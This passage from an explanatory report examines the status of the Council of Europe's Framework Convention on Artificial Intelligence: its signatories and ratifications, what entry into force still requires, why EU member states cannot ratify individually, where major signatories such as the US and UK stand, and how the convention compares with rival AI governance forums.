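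| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina (ratified 28 October 2026) | |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same total of 21 signatories when Albania signed: 15 member states, five non-member states and the EU. Six of the eleven non-members that negotiated the treaty have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Uruguay is the only one of the five Latin American negotiators to have signed, and no non-member has signed since.

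The EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing it. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (The headline is wrong, because the EU had already signed in 2024 and Parliament was consenting to ratification.) The EU's governments approved in April, and the EU ratified on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

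Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than eleven months to ratify the convention. On the same day, it ratified two unrelated treaties, on trafficking in human organs and on the protection of lawyers, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The government may have been clearing a backlog, so its ratification is weak evidence of enthusiasm for AI rules. The Council of Europe's November list shows no further signatures or ratifications of the convention.

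Nobody had ratified the treaty as of August 2025. The United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova have not ratified it since, and France has not signed it. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly lists these four among the states that had ratified in an update dated August 2025, which also gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force.

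Some published totals differ only because they count signatories differently. Rotenberg gives 37 signatories for January 2025, when the treaty record listed 11, because he counts the EU as 27 states. By his method the total would now be 47. Some web pages give a total of more than 50, which is wrong by either method.

### What is missing for entry into force?

Under Article 30(3), the convention enters into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is not a member of the organisation. Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards both totals, so the convention has two of the five ratifications it needs and one of the three it needs from member states.

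If Japan, Canada and the United States all ratified now, the convention would have five ratifications but would still not be in force, because only one would be from a member state. Ratification by Norway, Switzerland and Japan would be enough. Ratification by Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would also be enough, so the treaty could take effect without any Party from outside Europe.

Once both conditions are met, the usual three-month wait applies. If the last required ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, the earliest date still possible.

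When the convention opened for signature, Pejčinović Burić hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly" (quoted in Werner). The first came 20 months later, which is slower than she hoped but not slow for the Council of Europe, whose Convention 108 took four years.

### Why can't the EU's member states make up the numbers?

Article 30 lets each of the EU's 27 member states sign and ratify, but EU law stops them because only the Union may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. The Council of the European Union concluded that this rule applies because the convention overlaps with the AI Act and with EU law on discrimination, data protection, political advertising and defective products.

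France and Germany therefore cannot provide the missing ratifications, which must come from the 19 member states outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed; Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Bosnia and Herzegovina has already ratified, so the other two member-state ratifications will most likely come from the 14 that have signed but not ratified.

This pool is much smaller than observers expected. Hoxtell wrote in November 2025 that EU members would probably be the largest bloc of early ratifiers. Five months later, the EU's decision replaced 27 possible ratifications with one. The EU's fallback of letting its members join as well cannot help bring the convention into force, because it depends on voting rules that the Conference of the Parties will settle only afterward.

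Still, 14 candidates for two places is a reasonable ratio. Six of them (Albania, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine) are also candidates for EU membership. They would have to bring their laws into line with the AI Act before joining the Union, so they would probably have to do little more to ratify the convention. Hoxtell also thought the treaty would likely reach five ratifications, and doubted only whether it would get enough beyond that to matter.

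### Where do the larger signatories stand?

The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the United Kingdom have signed the convention, but none has ratified it. By early December 2026, the American, British and Israeli signatures were 27 months old, the Canadian and Japanese signatures almost 22 months old, and Uruguay's 15 months old. The EU completed the whole process in less than 27 months.

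These delays do not show that the five governments other than the US government have lost interest in the treaty. For domestic reasons, states often take years to ratify Council of Europe treaties, and several have taken years to act on invitations to join the Budapest Convention. But signatories have no deadline to ratify, and the convention does not penalise those that never do.

The United Kingdom's decision on whether to ratify matters most for entry into force. Of the 14 remaining member-state signatories, it has by far the largest AI industry, and its ratification would count towards both conditions. But its ratification is doubtful. Hoxtell groups it with the United States as a government that prefers light regulation and prioritises economic growth and national security, and the UK sided with the United States in the dispute over private companies.

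To ratify the convention, a US president would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Hoxtell judges ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. That judgement rests on an interview with one government participant in the negotiations, but the administration's conduct supports it. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against "excessive" regulation, and the American delegation refused to back a commitment to "sustainable and inclusive" AI, Worldcrunch reported. Canada and Japan signed the convention at an event held as part of the same summit.

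President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to leave 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The White House order, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, does not name the AI convention. This does not indicate approval, because the review behind the order covered treaties to which the United States is a party, and it is not a party to this one. The review is also still going on.

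The domestic basis for ratification has also shrunk. According to Rotenberg, the State Department argued in 2024 that the convention matched existing American policy, citing executive orders and guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. The Trump administration later rescinded the Biden executive order on AI, so a future president who wanted to ratify might have to rebuild some of that policy first.

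### What is an unratified American signature worth?

The United States' signature has very little legal force. A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the United States can end even that duty by announcing that it will not join, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. As of October 2026, its signature of the AI convention still stood.

Signing does not make a state a Party, and only Parties sit in the Conference of the Parties, so the government that did most to loosen the rules on companies would have no vote on how to interpret them. A later administration could still ratify without signing again or seeking an invitation.

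The signature might also have persuaded other governments to sign. Rotenberg expected the United States to significantly influence whether outside states signed and ratified, as it had with the Budapest Convention. But Canada, Japan and Uruguay all signed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, evidently without needing US encouragement. It is unclear whether they will ratify without it.

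### Does the treaty cover the countries that build AI?

A large share of AI developers are based in places that have signed the treaty. The signatories include the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU, which all have substantial AI industries. Only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified the treaty.

The EU's ratification reaches American companies that place AI systems on the EU market only through the AI Act and other EU law, which bind them anyway. The treaty also obliges the EU under international law to keep such rules in place.

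China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations and have not signed. Hoxtell sees their absence and the limited representation of poorer countries as a gap in the treaty's legitimacy. The objection is strongest for India, a democracy whose government, in Hoxtell's account, wants to balance innovation with regulation. China's absence was partly deliberate. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, and one of Hoxtell's interviewees said the treaty could be used in the contest with Beijing. A treaty written for that purpose can hardly be faulted for not attracting China, but it cannot govern what Chinese developers do at home.

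The treaty's reach also depends on which territories each signatory applies it to. Ukraine has declared that the convention will not apply in areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control of them. The EU has declared that it will apply in all territories where the EU's treaties apply, which include French Guiana in South America and Réunion in the Indian Ocean. These are so far the only places outside Europe, apart from a few Atlantic and Caribbean islands and similar outposts, where a ratifying signatory has agreed to apply the convention.

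### Has outreach to Africa and Latin America worked?

The drafting committee made these two regions its priority. Hanne Juncher, a senior Council of Europe official, discussed the convention with the African Union in Cairo in November 2024. After Canada and Japan signed in Paris, the Council of Europe held an event on African engagement in AI governance (Council of Europe, 2025).

Hoxtell credits the outreach with Uruguay's signature and with interest from Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon in becoming observers. Uruguay's signature is weak evidence of the outreach's effect, because the country had helped draft the treaty and already had the right to sign. The other six countries did not help draft it, nor did any other African state, so all of them must be invited before they can join.

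HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and any government may use it, whether or not it has signed the convention. A training course in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. The treaty may have its widest short-term influence through HUDERIA, since a ministry can adopt the method without waiting for anyone's consent. That influence also depends on funding, and Hoxtell notes that the Council of Europe's budget has been under strain since it expelled Russia.

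### How do informed observers rate its chances?

Rotenberg is among the most favourable commentators on the convention. He presents it as a successor to the Council of Europe's cybercrime and data protection treaties, and lists endorsements from the International Bar Association and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Virginia Dignum. He helped draft the convention, which is a reason for some caution about his assessment. It also dates from early 2025 and relied on strong American support that has since disappeared.

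Hoxtell is more doubtful. He thinks the convention is unlikely to become the dominant global framework and will probably exist alongside regional laws, national laws and voluntary principles. He warns that without ratifications by major countries outside Europe, it could end up as "a purely European instrument with global aspirations but little legitimacy". In 2025, he considered this outcome more likely than it had been when negotiations began in 2022.

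He also sees ways the convention could spread. A country with little experience of regulating AI could use it as an easy starting point, because it sets out principles and leaves the methods open. If a few important states ratified, others might follow to have a say in the Conference of the Parties while its rules were still taking shape.

Events since his report support the doubts more than the hopes. The EU ratified within six months, as he had urged, but all four states that have signed since then are Council of Europe members, and both ratifications have come from Europe. The non-European states that could start the chain he describes, especially Japan and Canada, have not ratified.

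### What do rival forums offer?

Most international agreements on AI have more members than the convention but impose fewer obligations. According to Hoxtell, 48 countries and the EU have adopted the OECD's AI principles, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics applies to all 194 UNESCO members, including China and India. Neither is legally binding, whereas a Party to the convention would have to set up an oversight body and report on what it had done.

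The United Nations is the most natural place for a treaty that includes China and India. In November 2026 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Hoxtell had already concluded that UN efforts were unlikely to produce meaningful regulation soon because members' political systems differ so widely. He also points to cybercrime, where states that disliked the Budapest Convention's standards promoted a weaker alternative at the UN. The AI convention could provoke the same reaction if it became influential.

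The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from the same month, is a smaller and quicker kind of agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

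The Call and the convention overlap less than their titles suggest. The convention concerns what governments do to protect people's rights, and it exempts most research on unreleased systems. Companies cannot join it. The Call deals directly with developers and the safety of what they build, but it depends on their voluntary cooperation. Canada has now signed both, and neither signature obliges it to pass a law.
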